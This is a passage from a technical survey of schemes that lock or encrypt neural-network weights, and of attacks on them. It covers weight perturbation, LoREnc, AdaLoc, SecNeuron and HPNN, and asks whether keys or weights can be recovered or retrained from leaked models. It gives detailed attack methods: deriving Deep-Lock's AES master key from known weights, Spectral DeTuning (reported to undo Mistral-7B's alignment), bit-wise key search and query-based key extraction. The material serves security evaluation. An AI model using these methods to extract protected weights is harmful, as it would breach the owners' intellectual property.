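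They tested it on ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories, so random guessing scores 0.1%. Altering 20 weights per layer cut ResNet-101's accuracy from 77.38% to 0.144%. That is about 2,000 of its roughly 44 million weights, or about 0.0045%, slightly less than the share in the two smaller AdvParams networks. ResNet-18's accuracy fell from 69.75% to 0.704% with 20 altered weights per layer, and VGG-16's fell from 71.59% to 0.818% with 30.

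Since every shift has the same size, the key needs only the position of each altered weight and one bit for the direction of its shift. By Cai and colleagues' formula, this takes about 30 bits per altered weight in ResNet-101, or less than 8 KB in total. The chip unlocks each layer shortly before using it and locks it again afterwards, so an attacker who interrupts it never finds all the layers unlocked at once.

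A larger ε does more damage but is easier to spot. In ResNet-18, weights shifted by 0.1 stayed within the normal range of their layers, while many of those shifted by 0.5 were outliers. Cai and colleagues consider concealment crucial because an attacker who knows the exact positions of the shifted weights can work out the rest with little effort.

### Why damage isn't secrecy

In the locked traffic-sign network, 23,398,032 weights keep their original values, and anyone with the file can read them. Just 48 wrong values lower its accuracy to 6.94%, so the low accuracy doesn't mean that much of the model is missing. If the file were encrypted with AES, a thief would have no correct weights to start from.

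Cai and colleagues found some evidence that a locked network still holds information useful to an attacker. They used the locked ResNet-101 to create adversarial images, which reduced the working version's accuracy from 77.38% to 60.49%. Images made with the original weights reduced it much further, to 24.39%. The researchers attribute the effect of the locked weights partly to characteristics of the network that survive the lock.

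A large number of possible keys may not protect the model, because a thief might be able to find the encrypted weights one at a time. Cai and colleagues note that there are about 3.4 × 10<sup>41</sup> ways to choose 20 weights from 1,000 candidates in a single layer. But repairing one weight can lower the loss slightly, and the thief can measure this with a few labelled images, keep the repair and look for the next. This approach fails against AES because a key with 127 of its 128 bits correct produces output as random as any other wrong key.

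Encrypting too few neurons can leave a model partly usable without authorisation. *PrivDNN* (2026) tests a scheme that encrypts whole neurons, and reports that unauthorised users still got 55.90% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with the fewest encrypted neurons, and 9.78% with the most. On traffic signs, their accuracy fell from 68.95% to 1.01%. *PrivDNN* also warns that encrypting fewer neurons may make the model easier to recover.

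AdvParams and sparse fast gradient encryption alter weights reversibly, but neither has a cryptographic proof of secrecy. *Towards Provable (In)Secure Model Weight Release Schemes* (2025) sets out what such a proof would need. It defines exactly how an owner generates keys and turns the original weights into a released version, and how users run that version, then states each security property as a game with precise rules. A large drop in accuracy doesn't prove that a scheme has any of these properties, because it only shows how the locked model performs when nobody tries to repair it.

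Using a cryptographic function to generate the key doesn't solve the problem by itself. *A Model Obfuscation and Controllable Authorization Scheme for Deep Learning* (2026) alters a network so that it needs a correction factor, 1/α, at certain layers. The owner splits each factor into two parts that multiply to give 1/α, builds one part into the weights, and derives the other from a master key with HMAC-SHA256, a standard keyed function whose outputs look random. Authorised users receive the second part in an encrypted credential. HMAC prevents a thief without the master key from computing the missing factors, but the thief may still be able to estimate them from the readable weights.

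### LoREnc and perceptual encryption

Ahn, Kwon and colleagues (2026) acknowledge this limit in *LoREnc*. They aim for practical resistance to known attacks rather than formal cryptographic security. They compare their method to perceptual encryption, an idea from video protection in which scrambling part of the signal can spoil the picture without hiding every bit. LoREnc applies this idea to large models that users adapt with LoRA. This popular method leaves a weight matrix W unchanged and adds the product of two much smaller matrices, B and A, so the adapted model computes with W + BA.

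LoREnc uses singular value decomposition, a standard technique that writes any matrix as a sum of simple patterns, ordered from strongest to weakest. For example, the matrix with rows (3, 1) and (1, 3) is the sum of a stronger pattern with rows (2, 2) and (2, 2) and a weaker one with rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Removing the stronger pattern changes the output for the input (1, 1) from (4, 4) to (0, 0), but the input (1, −1) still gives (2, −2).

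The owner removes the strongest few patterns, four by default, from each protected matrix:

L = UΣV<sup>T</sup>  
W′ = W − L

Here Σ holds the strengths of the removed patterns, and U and V hold their directions. The device stores only W′. To make up for the loss, the owner adds the missing patterns to the adapter:

B′ = [B, UΣ<sup>1/2</sup>]  
A′ = [A, Σ<sup>1/2</sup>V<sup>T</sup>]

B′ has extra columns and A′ has matching extra rows, so their product is BA + L. The authorised model therefore computes W′ + B′A′ = W + BA, exactly as before.

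An unprotected adapter would now give away the missing patterns, so LoREnc locks it as well. The owner decomposes B′A′ in the same way and splits it into two products. K<sub>B</sub>K<sub>A</sub> contains the strongest patterns and serves as the key, which stays in secure hardware. B\*A\* contains the rest and goes onto the device. The owner also multiplies B\* by a random rotation matrix and A\* by its inverse, which leaves their product unchanged but hides a regularity that would reveal the lock. During use, the software computes

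W′ + B\*A\* + K<sub>B</sub>K<sub>A</sub> = W + BA

Even an authorised user never receives W on its own. Someone who collects several adapted versions of one model might still try to recover W with the Spectral DeTuning attack.

Ahn and colleagues tested LoREnc on Stable Diffusion 1.5, which generates images from text. Without the key, its CLIP score, a measure of how well images match their captions, fell from 0.267 to 0.118, and the images lost any recognisable structure. With the key, the results matched the original apart from tiny rounding errors. The team also tested two language models using perplexity, which measures how uncertain a model is about the next token. Locking the models raised GPT-2's perplexity by 120 and Llama 3's by 8,793. Asked to continue a sentence about a video game, the locked GPT-2 repeated the letter "a" and a quotation mark.

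The increase in GPT-2's perplexity is smaller than it looks, because choosing at random from its vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens would give a perplexity of about 50,000. The locked version must therefore still contain a good deal of information about English, even if it can't produce a sentence.

Ahn and colleagues prove that removing the strongest patterns changes the matrix more than removing any other set of the same size. They conclude that LoREnc mathematically guarantees collapse without the key, but their proof covers only the distance between two matrices, not the quality of a model's output. Their supplementary test on Sana-0.6B, a compact image generator, provides a counterexample. With four patterns removed from each matrix, the locked model still drew recognisable dogs and aeroplanes. They had to remove 16 to eliminate the images' structure entirely.

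LoREnc changes every number in a protected matrix, but the difference between W′ and W has a very simple form. In a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a difference made up of four patterns takes about 33,000 numbers to describe, or 0.2% of the nearly 17 million entries. Comparing individual weights with the originals would therefore overstate how much of the matrix is hidden.

### A lock that survives updates

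Owners often update a model after releasing it, and an update can remove the lock by accident. In *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free*, Wang and colleagues present AdaLoc, a lock designed for this case. In each layer, AdaLoc adds up the absolute values of each neuron's weights and picks the 5% of neurons with the largest totals. It stores their weights and positions as the key and sets those weights to zero in the released file. This requires no training data, whereas AdvParams needs labelled images.

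Under AdaLoc, only the weights in the key change when the owner fine-tunes the model for a new task. Authorised users receive the new key values and insert them into the locked file they already have. Wang and colleagues compared AdaLoc with AdvParams and two other locks, NNSplitter and CoreLocker, by locking a ResNet-152 trained on handwritten digits and then adapting it to CIFAR-10. Without the key, the updated model scored 91.80% under AdvParams, 93.40% under NNSplitter, 80.07% under CoreLocker and 10.00% under AdaLoc. With the key, the AdaLoc model scored 91.26%.

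The AdaLoc result follows from the design. The released file doesn't change during an update, so it can't contain anything the model learned from the new photographs. This is a stronger reason than a drop in accuracy to expect the lock to protect the new task, but it doesn't apply to the original task, for which 95% of the trained weights remain readable.

This approach gives up the advantage of a small key. For a model with 8 billion weights, 5% is 400 million numbers, or about 800 MB at two bytes each. The AdvParams key for Fashion-MNIST was only 23 positions and shifts. Smaller shares worked for easy tasks such as CIFAR-10, but 1% to 4% wasn't enough for DenseNet-121 on CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories.

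Confining updates to the key can also make them less effective. In Wang and colleagues' experiments with language models, DeBERTa reached 74.50% with full fine-tuning and 66.20% with AdaLoc on TweetEval, a set of tweets labelled by sentiment. These results contradict their claim that AdaLoc equals or outperforms full fine-tuning on every benchmark.

They also prove that zeroing the largest weights lowers an upper limit on how much a network's outputs can vary. Zeroing 5% of the weights lowers the limit by at least 5% per layer, so at most 44% of it remains after 16 layers. This theorem doesn't guarantee the near-random accuracy seen in their experiments.

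### Different keys for different tasks

In *SECNEURON*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2025) use a real cipher. They want to let a developer release one encrypted language model and give each customer access to some of its abilities. A hospital, for instance, could use the model for medical questions but not for writing code.

The developer first measures how active each neuron is on sample texts for each task. A neuron's score for a task is

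score = activity on this task − λ × highest activity on any other task

where λ controls how heavily the score penalises neurons that also serve other tasks. The software picks the highest-scoring neurons for each task and divides them into groups that don't overlap. With two tasks, this gives one group for each task, one for neurons that both tasks need, and one for all the neurons that neither task selected. Each group gets its own AES key.

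A user with permission for either task can decrypt the shared neurons, and a user with permission for any task can decrypt the unselected ones. The developer enforces these rules with attribute-based encryption, which ties each AES key to a condition such as "the institution is a hospital and has a licence". Only a user whose credentials meet the condition can decrypt that key. To change a user's permissions, the developer sends them a new credential of less than a kilobyte, and they keep the same model file.

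Encrypted neurons would disrupt the authorised tasks if they stayed in the network, so the user's software removes them. It detects them by the huge values that scrambled exponents produce in floating-point models, and by values that are spread too evenly in models with one-byte weights.

For language models, accuracy here means the share of next tokens that the model predicts correctly. Wang, Du and colleagues report these results for Gemma-2-27B, an open model from Google:

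| Locked tasks | Health | Email | Code | Maths | Stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.99% | 63.03% | 81.99% | 86.35% | 60.08% |
| Health, code | 27.76% | 59.95% | 50.75% | 84.95% | 59.41% |
| Health, maths | 27.00% | 60.56% | 78.20% | 47.03% | 59.25% |
| Health, email, code | 21.64% | 29.44% | 36.73% | 82.69% | 55.95% |
| All | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |

Locking a task clearly reduces the model's accuracy on it, but by less than the paper's abstract claims. The abstract reports accuracy below 25% on locked tasks and a loss of no more than 2% on authorised ones. In the table, locked code still reaches 50.75% in one case, and authorised stories lose about four percentage points in another. Wang, Du and colleagues argue that some accuracy must remain because any language model can guess common next words. They also show a locked model that no longer writes meaningful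 code. On a collection of malicious programs, accuracy fell from 59% to 15%.

Someone with no permissions gets nothing useful, because the developer encrypts the unselected neurons too. SecNeuron is therefore closer to full encryption than to AdvParams, and only its decryption is selective. Under its security theorem, an attacker can't tell which of two sets of neurons a ciphertext contains if AES in counter mode and the attribute-based encryption are secure. The theorem doesn't cover how well a user can perform a forbidden task with the neurons they are allowed to decrypt, and the evidence on that is experimental.

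The published algorithm may not meet the theorem's conditions. It uses the same AES key for every neuron in a group and starts the counter for neuron n at n. If the counter increases by one per 16-byte block, the second block of neuron 5 and the first block of neuron 6 both use counter value 6, and the software XORs them with the same bits. Giving each neuron a separate range of counter values would prevent this reuse. CryptoTensors avoids it by using a separate key for each tensor. The algorithm also calls for 64-bit AES keys, which don't exist, although the paper assumes 128-bit keys elsewhere.

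Users can also combine the neurons they have unlocked. A customer with permission for health questions and another with permission for code can together perform both tasks, and a group whose permissions cover every task can rebuild the original model. Wang, Du and colleagues exclude this collusion from their threat model and suggest stricter access rules or secure hardware for developers who need to prevent it.

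## Can the key or the original weights be recovered from a leaked locked model?

If the owner has encrypted the file properly with AES-GCM, a thief without the key has no practical way to recover the key or the original weights. A thief may already know some of the weights in a CryptoTensors file. AES-GCM XORs the weights with bits that AES generates from the key and a counter, so the thief can recover the bits used for the known weights by XORing those weights with their ciphertext. Those bits encrypt nothing else in the file. To use them to find the key, or the bits that encrypt the next weight, the thief would have to break AES, and cryptographers have found no practical way to do that since the United States adopted the cipher in 2001.

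Guessing the key doesn't work either. A billion computers that each tested a billion keys per second would need nearly 11 trillion years to try every 128-bit key.

This protection fails if a scheme reuses the same bits, as SecNeuron's published algorithm appears to do. Someone who knew one neuron's weights could then decrypt the weights in another neuron that were encrypted with the same bits.

### One known weight in Deep-Lock

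Deep-Lock applies one XOR and one S-box lookup, while AES uses at least ten rounds. The calculation below is derived from the formulas in *Deep-Lock*. It isn't a published attack, and nobody appears to have run it against a network locked this way.

Undoing the public S-box turns a locked weight w′ into w ⊕ k, the original weight XORed with its working key. If the thief knows the original weight, a second XOR removes it:

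k = InvSbox[w′] ⊕ w

The weight 0.5 from the earlier example, 3F 00 00 00, became FA F3 59 47 when locked. The inverse S-box turns FA back into 14, and 14 XOR 3F is 2B, the first byte of the working key. The other three bytes of the weight are zero, so the inverse S-box directly gives the rest of the key, 7E 15 16. Recovering all 32 bits takes four table lookups and four XORs.

### From four working keys to the master key

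In the standard AES-128 key schedule, the first four of the 44 words, numbered 0 to 3, are the master key itself. The schedule computes each later word from two earlier ones:

k<sub>i</sub> = k<sub>i−4</sub> ⊕ k<sub>i−1</sub>

When i is a multiple of four, the rule first rotates the bytes of k<sub>i−1</sub>, passes them through the S-box and XORs in a public constant. Both versions of the rule work backwards, so anyone with four consecutive words can compute the word before them, then the one before that, until they reach the master key.

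In the AES standard's example, words 6 and 7 are 23A33939 and 2A6C7605. XORing them gives 09CF4F3C, which is word 3, the last quarter of the master key. Three more steps, which also use words 4 and 5, give the other three quarters.

Cold boot attacks already use these relations against ordinary AES. The attacker copies a computer's memory after cutting the power, by which time some bits have decayed, and uses the links between round keys to correct the errors. *Recovering AES Keys with a Deep Cold Boot Attack* (2021) combines a neural network with a logic solver to do this. Deep-Lock is easier to attack, because each known weight gives an exact key word and the thief needs only the file.

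Recovering the master key this way assumes that Deep-Lock stores weights as 32-bit numbers, assigns the key schedule's words to them in a known order, and either repeats the 44 words or extends them by the same rule. The *Deep-Lock* paper does not specify these details. If the working keys came from counter mode instead, a known weight would still reveal its own key but no others.

If the words repeat, the four known weights can be anywhere in the model, as long as they use four consecutive words of the schedule. In NN-Lock, where each weight is a single byte, the thief would need 16 known weights instead of four.

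### Where known weights come from

Some weights are easy to predict. Pruning, a common way to shrink a model, sets unimportant weights to zero. Normalisation layers, which rescale the values passing through a network, usually start training with every scale at 1 and every shift at 0, and they keep those settings if the owner freezes them.

Public models are a much larger source of known weights. A company that fine-tunes an open model often leaves some layers unchanged, and a single unchanged layer can contain millions of weights. Anyone who identifies the open model from the leaked model's tensor names and shapes can download those weights.

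Number formats can also reveal parts of the weights. Many models use bfloat16, a 16-bit format that drops the last two bytes of a 32-bit number. If the owner saves such a model in 32-bit format, the last two bytes of every weight are zero, which exposes half of every working key. With the standard schedule, the thief can compute the rest from those halves without knowing any complete weight.

Giving each customer a copy locked under a different master key allows another attack. An attacker with two copies can undo the S-box in each and XOR the results, which cancels the weights and leaves the XOR of the two working keys. The S-box steps in the key schedule then narrow the possible master keys to few enough for a laptop to try.

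### Eight possible first bytes

Even without knowing a weight's exact value, the thief has a good idea of its size. The first byte of a 32-bit floating-point number contains the sign and most of the exponent, so weights between 2<sup>−7</sup> (about 0.008) and 2 in magnitude have only eight possible first bytes.

| Magnitude | First byte if positive | First byte if negative |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0078 to 0.031 | 3C | BC |
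| 0.031 to 0.125 | 3D | BD |
| 0.125 to 0.5 | 3E | BE |
| 0.5 to 2 | 3F | BF |

For the locked byte FA, this leaves eight candidates for the first key byte (28 to 2B and A8 to AB) instead of 256. Checking more weights locked with the same key byte doesn't rule any out, because XOR gives the same eight each time. But trained layers normally have many more weights near 0.05 than near 1, so if thousands of weights share a key byte, the thief can keep the candidates that give the most plausible spread of sizes. That leaves two, which differ only in the sign they give the weights, and testing both on a few labelled images should show which is right.

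The other three bytes of a weight are much closer to random, so this method alone wouldn't recover a whole working key. But it shows that Deep-Lock leaks information even when the thief doesn't know any weight's exact value.

### Comparing a locked model with its public base

Selective locks have a worse problem when the locked model is built from a public one. Suppose an owner fine-tunes an open model, leaves its early layers unchanged, and locks the result with AdvParams. In a layer that fine-tuning left unchanged, subtracting the open model's weights from the locked ones gives zero everywhere except at the positions the lock altered. Those positions and differences are the secret key for that layer.

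If the owner fine-tuned every layer, nearly all the weights would differ from the open model's. But fine-tuning usually moves each weight only slightly, while one AdvParams step moves a weight by 7% of its layer's range. The altered weights would probably stand out, and the thief could replace them with the open model's values, which should be close enough. This is also an inference from how the lock works, not a tested attack.

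AdaLoc doesn't hide the positions of its key weights, since it sets whole neurons to zero. If the locked model came from a public one, a thief could replace the zeroed weights with the public model's. That would restore the public model's abilities but not what the owner added, because AdaLoc keeps all later updates in the key. Wang and colleagues don't analyze attackers who exploit the rule for selecting key weights.

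Under AES-GCM, the comparison gives the thief nothing new. Knowing the open model's weights doesn't help with the ones the owner changed.

### Recovering a hidden base from its adapted copies

*Recovering the Pre-Fine-Tuning Weights of Generative Models* (Horwitz, Kahana and Hoshen, 2024) shows that someone with enough fine-tuned versions of a model can calculate the base weights, even if the owner kept them private. The method, Spectral DeTuning, applies when the owner used LoRA and merged each adapter into the weights, so each published matrix is the base matrix W plus a matrix of low rank r.

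The attack works on one matrix at a time:

1. Average the adapted versions to get a first guess at W.
2. Subtract the guess from each version and keep the r strongest patterns in the difference. These are an estimate of that version's adaptation.
3. Subtract each estimate from its version and average the results to get a better guess.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the guess stops changing.

The attacker can also work out r by subtracting one version from another, which cancels the base and leaves only the patterns of the two adaptations to count. The calculation is faster and more accurate if it starts with one pattern and gradually adds more.

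The attack recovered the base weights of Stable Diffusion 1.5 from five adapted versions on Civitai, a site where users share such models. The typical error was about one billionth, while the typical difference between an adapted version and the base was about 0.0003. Recovering the weights of Mistral-7B, a language model, took 12 versions at one stage of fine-tuning and eight at a later stage meant to align it with human preferences. The attack largely undid that alignment. It requires no data and does not run the model. Horwitz and colleagues estimate that a cluster of desktop graphics cards could recover Mistral-7B in under five minutes.

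Spectral DeTuning needs readable weights, so it matters for locks that leave most of the model readable. It doesn't break encryption, because AES ciphertexts of related models have no patterns in common. Horwitz and colleagues knew of no defence against the attack. Ahn and colleagues later tested LoREnc against it, using the same Stable Diffusion adapters, and the error in the recovered weights stayed high however many adapters the attack used. They also tested two simpler locks, one with a random key and one with a key taken from the adapter alone, and neither protected the base model.

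This result makes sense because LoREnc removes the same strong patterns from the base in every released file, so comparing the files can't recover them. But an unlocked LoREnc model computes with W + BA, the kind of matrix that Spectral DeTuning takes as input, so someone who could read several unlocked versions could still recover W. LoREnc would also be weak if the hidden base were a lightly fine-tuned open model, because subtracting the locked matrix from the open one would leave mostly the missing patterns.

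Schemes that rewrite the weights in another mathematical form can fail as well. TaylorMLP replaces the weights of some layers with the coefficients of an approximation, so that the public version works but runs up to eight times slower. *Towards Provable (In)Secure Model Weight Release Schemes* describes an attack that recovers the original weights from such a release, which would remove the slowdown.

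### Finding a key one bit at a time

Sometimes the thief can find the key by trial and error. *Attack on a PUF-based Secure Binary Neural Network* (Basak, Patil and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack on a lock for networks whose weights are all +1 or −1. The locked network recognises handwritten digits and has three layers of 512 neurons. The lock divides the 512 columns of each layer's weight matrix into 256 adjacent pairs, and each bit of a 256-bit key determines whether to swap one pair. The key comes from a physically unclonable function (PUF), a circuit whose output depends on tiny manufacturing differences, so each chip has its own key.

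The lock's designers reported that accuracy fell from 96.04% to 52.96% without the key. With a separate key for each layer, there would be 2<sup>768</sup> possible key combinations.

Basak and colleagues assumed that the attacker can read the swapped weights from the chip, knows the architecture, and has 5,000 labelled images. The attack starts with a key of all zeros. For each bit, it measures the network's accuracy with the corresponding pair of columns swapped and unswapped, and keeps the more accurate setting. A full pass takes 512 accuracy tests. They also tried blocks of four or eight bits, testing every combination within a block, because the best setting for one pair can depend on the others.

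| Search | Key bits recovered | Accuracy after recovery | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One bit at a time | 85.14% | 93.47% | 7 minutes |
| Blocks of four | 85.63% | 93.63% | 15 minutes |
| Blocks of eight | 86.99% | 93.92% | 59 minutes |

The original network scored 96.45%. The simplest search got 39 of the 256 bits wrong on average but still scored within three percentage points of the original, so many of the swaps must have little effect on the score. Larger blocks took much longer for little gain.

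The experiment was easier than a real attack might be, because Basak and colleagues used the same key for all three layers. They also seem to have measured the final accuracy on the images that guided the search, which would slightly inflate it. Their comparison also overstates the attack's advantage over training from scratch. A network of the same binary type trained on the 5,000 images reached only 59% accuracy, but ordinary classifiers can get well above 90% from that many handwritten digits. The attack shows that the key is easy to find, but a thief wouldn't need this model to read digits.

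### Querying a licensed device

An attacker with a working copy of the model has far more information. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Security of Logic Locking on Deep Neural Networks*, attacked HPNN, the lock that uses sign-flipping hardware keys and has to be built in during training. Their attacker has the weights and a licensed device, and can send the device any input and read its numerical outputs, but can't read the key inside it. These conditions fit a licensed user better than a thief who has only the file.

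The attack works because each neuron replaces a negative sum with zero. Suppose a neuron computes max(0, a − 0.5) when its key bit is 0. If the bit is 1, the hardware flips the sign and the neuron computes max(0, 0.5 − a). Both versions output zero at a = 0.5, but only the unflipped one switches on at 0.51, and only the flipped one at 0.49. To learn the key bit, the attacker sends both of these inputs to the device and checks which one changes its output from the value at a = 0.5.

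In a full network, the attacker uses the leaked weights to find an input that puts the chosen neuron exactly at zero, then looks for a small change to the input that affects no other neuron in the layer. The attacker works forward from the first layer, because finding these inputs requires the key bits of all earlier layers. If no such change exists, the attacker estimates the remaining bits by training on the device's outputs. The attacker checks each layer's key against the device before moving on, and tries flipping the least certain bits if the check fails.

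Li and colleagues recovered every key bit in all 12 of their tests. These are the results for the longest key in each network:

| Network | Key bits | Accuracy with right key | Accuracy with wrong keys | Queries | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-layer network, digits | 128 | 98.1% | 7.5% | 444 | 0.35 seconds |
| LeNet, digits | 128 | 99.0% | 16.4% | 1,464 | 10 seconds |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 196 | 95.2% | 94.9% | 122,744 | 21 minutes |
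| Vision transformer, CIFAR-10 | 196 | 98.9% | 98.0% | 95,808 | 1 hour 52 minutes |

In the two larger networks, wrong keys barely reduced accuracy, so a thief could have used the locked model without attacking it. An exact key would still help someone craft adversarial images against the working version.

Li and colleagues argue that the attack also works on locks that change single weights or use operations other than a sign flip, although they tested only HPNN. If they are right, anyone with the file and a licensed device could also attack a post-training lock of that kind.

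### When a nearly correct key is useful

The search by Basak and colleagues succeeds because accuracy tends to rise with each correct key bit. The attacker can work out the bits separately or in small groups, so the work grows with the length of the key rather than the number of possible keys. An attacker gets no such feedback from AES, because a nearly correct key is as useless as any other wrong key.

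Chip designers have dealt with this problem for years because they lock circuits with key bits in much the same way. *Logic Locking at the Frontiers of Machine Learning* (2021) describes GenUnlock, an attack that scores a set of candidate keys by how often the locked circuit's outputs match known correct ones. It combines and mutates the best candidates to make new ones, then repeats. The search can't make progress if every wrong key scores equally badly.

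*Towards Provable (In)Secure Model Weight Release Schemes* defines a test that any scheme with this kind of leak would fail. The attacker receives two sets of original weights and the released version of one of them, and must tell which set it came from. If the scheme is secure, the attacker does hardly better than guessing. AdvParams fails because the attacker can see which set matches the released weights almost everywhere. Deep-Lock with the standard key schedule also fails, because only the right set gives working keys that follow the schedule's rules.

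Some designers try to make partial keys useless without using a standard cipher. *LLA* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) proposes a lock for trained generative models that shuffles the outputs of selected neurons inside a modified AI chip. The researchers recognise that a few neurons with unusually large outputs could reveal the key. An attacker could switch off one neuron at a time to find those that matter most, then try every arrangement of only those neurons.

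LLA therefore mixes the selected outputs before shuffling them. In the simplest case, it replaces two outputs x and y with (x + y)/√2 and (x − y)/√2, so 10 and 0 both become about 7.1. Spreading large values over all the protected positions makes each key bit matter about equally and the bits depend on one another. Li and colleagues report that LLA, with 7,168 key bits and less than 0.1% extra computation, withstood a broad range of key searches. The designers ran these tests themselves, and the results don't rule out an attack that nobody has tried.

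## Can a leaked locked model be retrained without the key?

A thief who can't recover the key may still get a working model by retraining the locked one. In a fine-tuning attack, the thief starts from the locked weights and adjusts them to lower the loss on labelled examples. The new weights don't have to match the originals as long as the network is about as accurate. Deep-Lock's designers assume that the attacker has expertise, computing power and a "manifest dataset", meaning labelled data that resemble the training data but need not come from it.

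High accuracy after retraining doesn't prove that a lock has failed. A thief with labelled examples could also train a new network, or fine-tune a public model, without opening the stolen file. What the file is worth to the thief is

gain = accuracy from the locked weights − best accuracy without them

with the same data and computing power on both sides. If the gain is zero, the file is worthless to the thief, even if both networks reach 95%. Low accuracy after retraining isn't conclusive either, since the researchers may have run the attack badly, and a real thief can always discard the file and start afresh.

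Most tests of model locks don't compare retraining a locked model with training a new one from scratch on the same data. The papers on Deep-Lock, AdvParams, AdaLoc and LoREnc all report how well the retrained model performs, but none includes the from-scratch result.

### What fifty images can restore

The brightness network from the section on selective encryption shows why readable weights help a thief. The lock changed one weight from 1 to −0.12, so the network classified every picture as "right". Suppose the thief has the same two labelled pictures and retrains the second layer. The gradient for the altered weight is about −0.18, so a single step with a learning rate of 1 raises the weight to about 0.06, which is enough for the network to classify both pictures correctly again. The thief doesn't need to know which weight the owner changed, and the first layer already works.

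*SpanKey* (Yan, 2026) builds its lock in during training, so it appears here only for comparison. It alters the values passing through the network with a secret signal, and trains the network to put inputs into an extra "reject" class when the signal is wrong. A small network for handwritten digits classified 99.0% of images correctly with the signal and 0.9% without it.

Yan then removed the reject class and retrained only the last layer, using ten passes over a few labelled images. Yan compared the retrained network with a new one trained on the same images.

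| Labelled images | Locked network, retrained | New network | Gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 97.9% | 64.8% | 33.1 |
| 100 | 98.7% | 72.3% | 26.4 |
| 500 | 98.8% | 88.9% | 9.9 |
| 1,000 | 99.0% | 93.4% | 5.6 |
| 5,000 | 99.1% | 96.9% | 2.2 |

Retraining every layer gave almost the same results, so the earlier layers must still have been extracting useful features, even though the locked network's accuracy was only 0.9%. The gain shrinks as the data increase because digits are easy to learn and the new network soon matches the retrained one. On a harder task, the new network would need far more data to do so.

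Reusing leaked layers doesn't always help. When Yan kept only the first layer, froze it and trained a new classifier on its outputs, accuracy with 50 images was 58.8%, compared with 64.8% for a network trained from scratch. It remained slightly lower even with 5,000 images. Yan attributes this to the secret signal contaminating the features. But the network trained from scratch could adjust all its layers, while the other relied on a single frozen layer. Without the same test on an unlocked network, it's hard to tell how much of the difference came from the lock.

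### Why Deep-Lock stayed at chance

Deep-Lock simulated an attacker who had 10% of the training data and used it to retrain all three of the paper's locked networks. Accuracy never rose above random guessing, and the paper concludes that Deep-Lock is robust against fine-tuning.

For digits, Deep-Lock's attack data was 10% of the training set, or 6,000 images. Yan's new network reached 96.9% accuracy with 5,000. The two networks have different designs, but both are small convolutional classifiers, so a thief with Deep-Lock's attack data could almost certainly have got well above 90% by training a new network instead of starting from the locked weights. Deep-Lock's attack therefore stayed at chance because it used the data badly.

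An attacker probably can't train from the scrambled weights. If Deep-Lock stores weights as 32-bit floating-point numbers, locking turns some of them into "not a number" and makes others enormous. A single undefined weight can make the loss and gradients undefined, and the first update can then spread the problem to every weight it touches. An attacker would notice this within seconds and reinitialise the network, replacing the weights with small random numbers. The Deep-Lock paper doesn't report a test with reinitialised weights.

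Such a test would bring the accuracy well above chance, but it wouldn't reveal a weakness in the lock. A thief who reinitialises the network is training from scratch, and no lock can prevent that. The best a lock can do is reduce the gain to zero, and full encryption should achieve this as long as the thief can't recover the key or the weights. (Deep-Lock's simple cipher makes that a large condition.)

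The Deep-Lock paper contrasts its result with HPNN, a training-time lock that flips the signs of neurons' sums. It cites figures from the HPNN paper, whose attacker also had 10% of the training data and reached 82.43% on Fashion-MNIST and 78.53% on CIFAR-10. These figures don't show how much the locked HPNN weights helped. The CIFAR-10 result is higher than the 77.78% that Deep-Lock's own network scored unlocked after training on all the data, so the two experiments must have used different networks or training methods. The HPNN paper apparently also reports better accuracy from random starting weights than from locked ones, which would mean that the attack's success came from the data.

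### AdvParams under three attacks

AdvParams leaves more than 99.99% of the weights intact, so the locked model should be much easier to repair. Xue and colleagues tried fine-tuning, pruning and an adaptive attack by someone who knows the method but not the key. They fine-tuned on 10% of the test set (1,000 images each for Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10) and measured accuracy on the other 90%.

| State of the network | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Traffic signs |
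|---|---|---|---|
| Before locking | 91.01% | 92.02% | 94.85% |
| Locked | 10.36% | 10.86% | 6.94% |
| Fine-tuned, 10 passes | 11.06% | 30.69% | 33.52% |
| Fine-tuned, 50 passes | 32.71% | 39.12% | 50.92% |
| Fine-tuned, 100 passes | 51.14% | 43.80% | 61.66% |
| Pruned, best result | 17.65% | 15.51% | 8.21% |
| Adaptive attack | 56.28% | 62.03% | 63.92% |

Xue and colleagues describe AdvParams as robust against all three attacks. They write in the introduction that accuracy after the attacks remains "as low as 17.64%", but that figure comes from pruning alone. Accuracy after the other two attacks was between 43.80% and 63.92%.

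Accuracy on Fashion-MNIST was still rising when fine-tuning stopped, with a gain of seven percentage points in the last ten passes. The final 51.14% is also suspiciously low, because simple classifiers trained from scratch on 1,000 of these clothing images normally exceed 70%. The attack started with nearly all the right weights and still did worse, so it was probably badly tuned. The locked networks start with a loss of 12 or more, so the first gradients may be large enough to damage good weights before training repairs the altered ones. A lower learning rate might avoid this, but the paper doesn't give the rate used.

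A later experiment suggests that networks locked with AdvParams can be trained well. Wang and colleagues adapted a locked network to CIFAR-10, and it reached 91.80% accuracy without the key, against 94.27% with it. They were simulating an owner's update with plenty of data, so the result doesn't measure what a thief with 1,000 images would gain. But it makes it unlikely that the lock itself held accuracy down to 43.80%.

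Pruning was never a promising attack. An attacker who prunes a locked network deletes its smallest weights, hoping to remove the altered ones. But AdvParams chooses which weights to alter by their gradient and keeps them within the layer's normal range, so there is no reason to expect them to be among the smallest. Deleting up to 90% of the weights without retraining can also ruin a network that was never locked.

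In the adaptive attack, the attacker tries to reverse the owner's procedure by computing gradients on the locked network, finding the weights that the method would have chosen, and removing the shift it would have added. This recovered between 57% and 65% of the accuracy lost to the lock. The recovery was probably incomplete because the locked network's gradients differ from those the owner saw, so the attacker sometimes corrects the wrong weights. Xue and colleagues don't report fine-tuning the repaired networks, which is the obvious next step for an attacker.

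### Which weights to hide

A lock's position in the network affects how easily retraining can remove it. *NNSplitter* (2023) tests a selective lock against attackers who have 1% to 10% of the training data, and the accuracy they reach generally rises with the amount of data. In one experiment, the lock altered weights in only one layer of VGG-11, an image classifier, changing the same number whether that layer was the first or the last. Altering the last layer lowered accuracy by less than two percentage points, and fine-tuning brought it back close to the original. Spreading the changes over many layers gave better protection.

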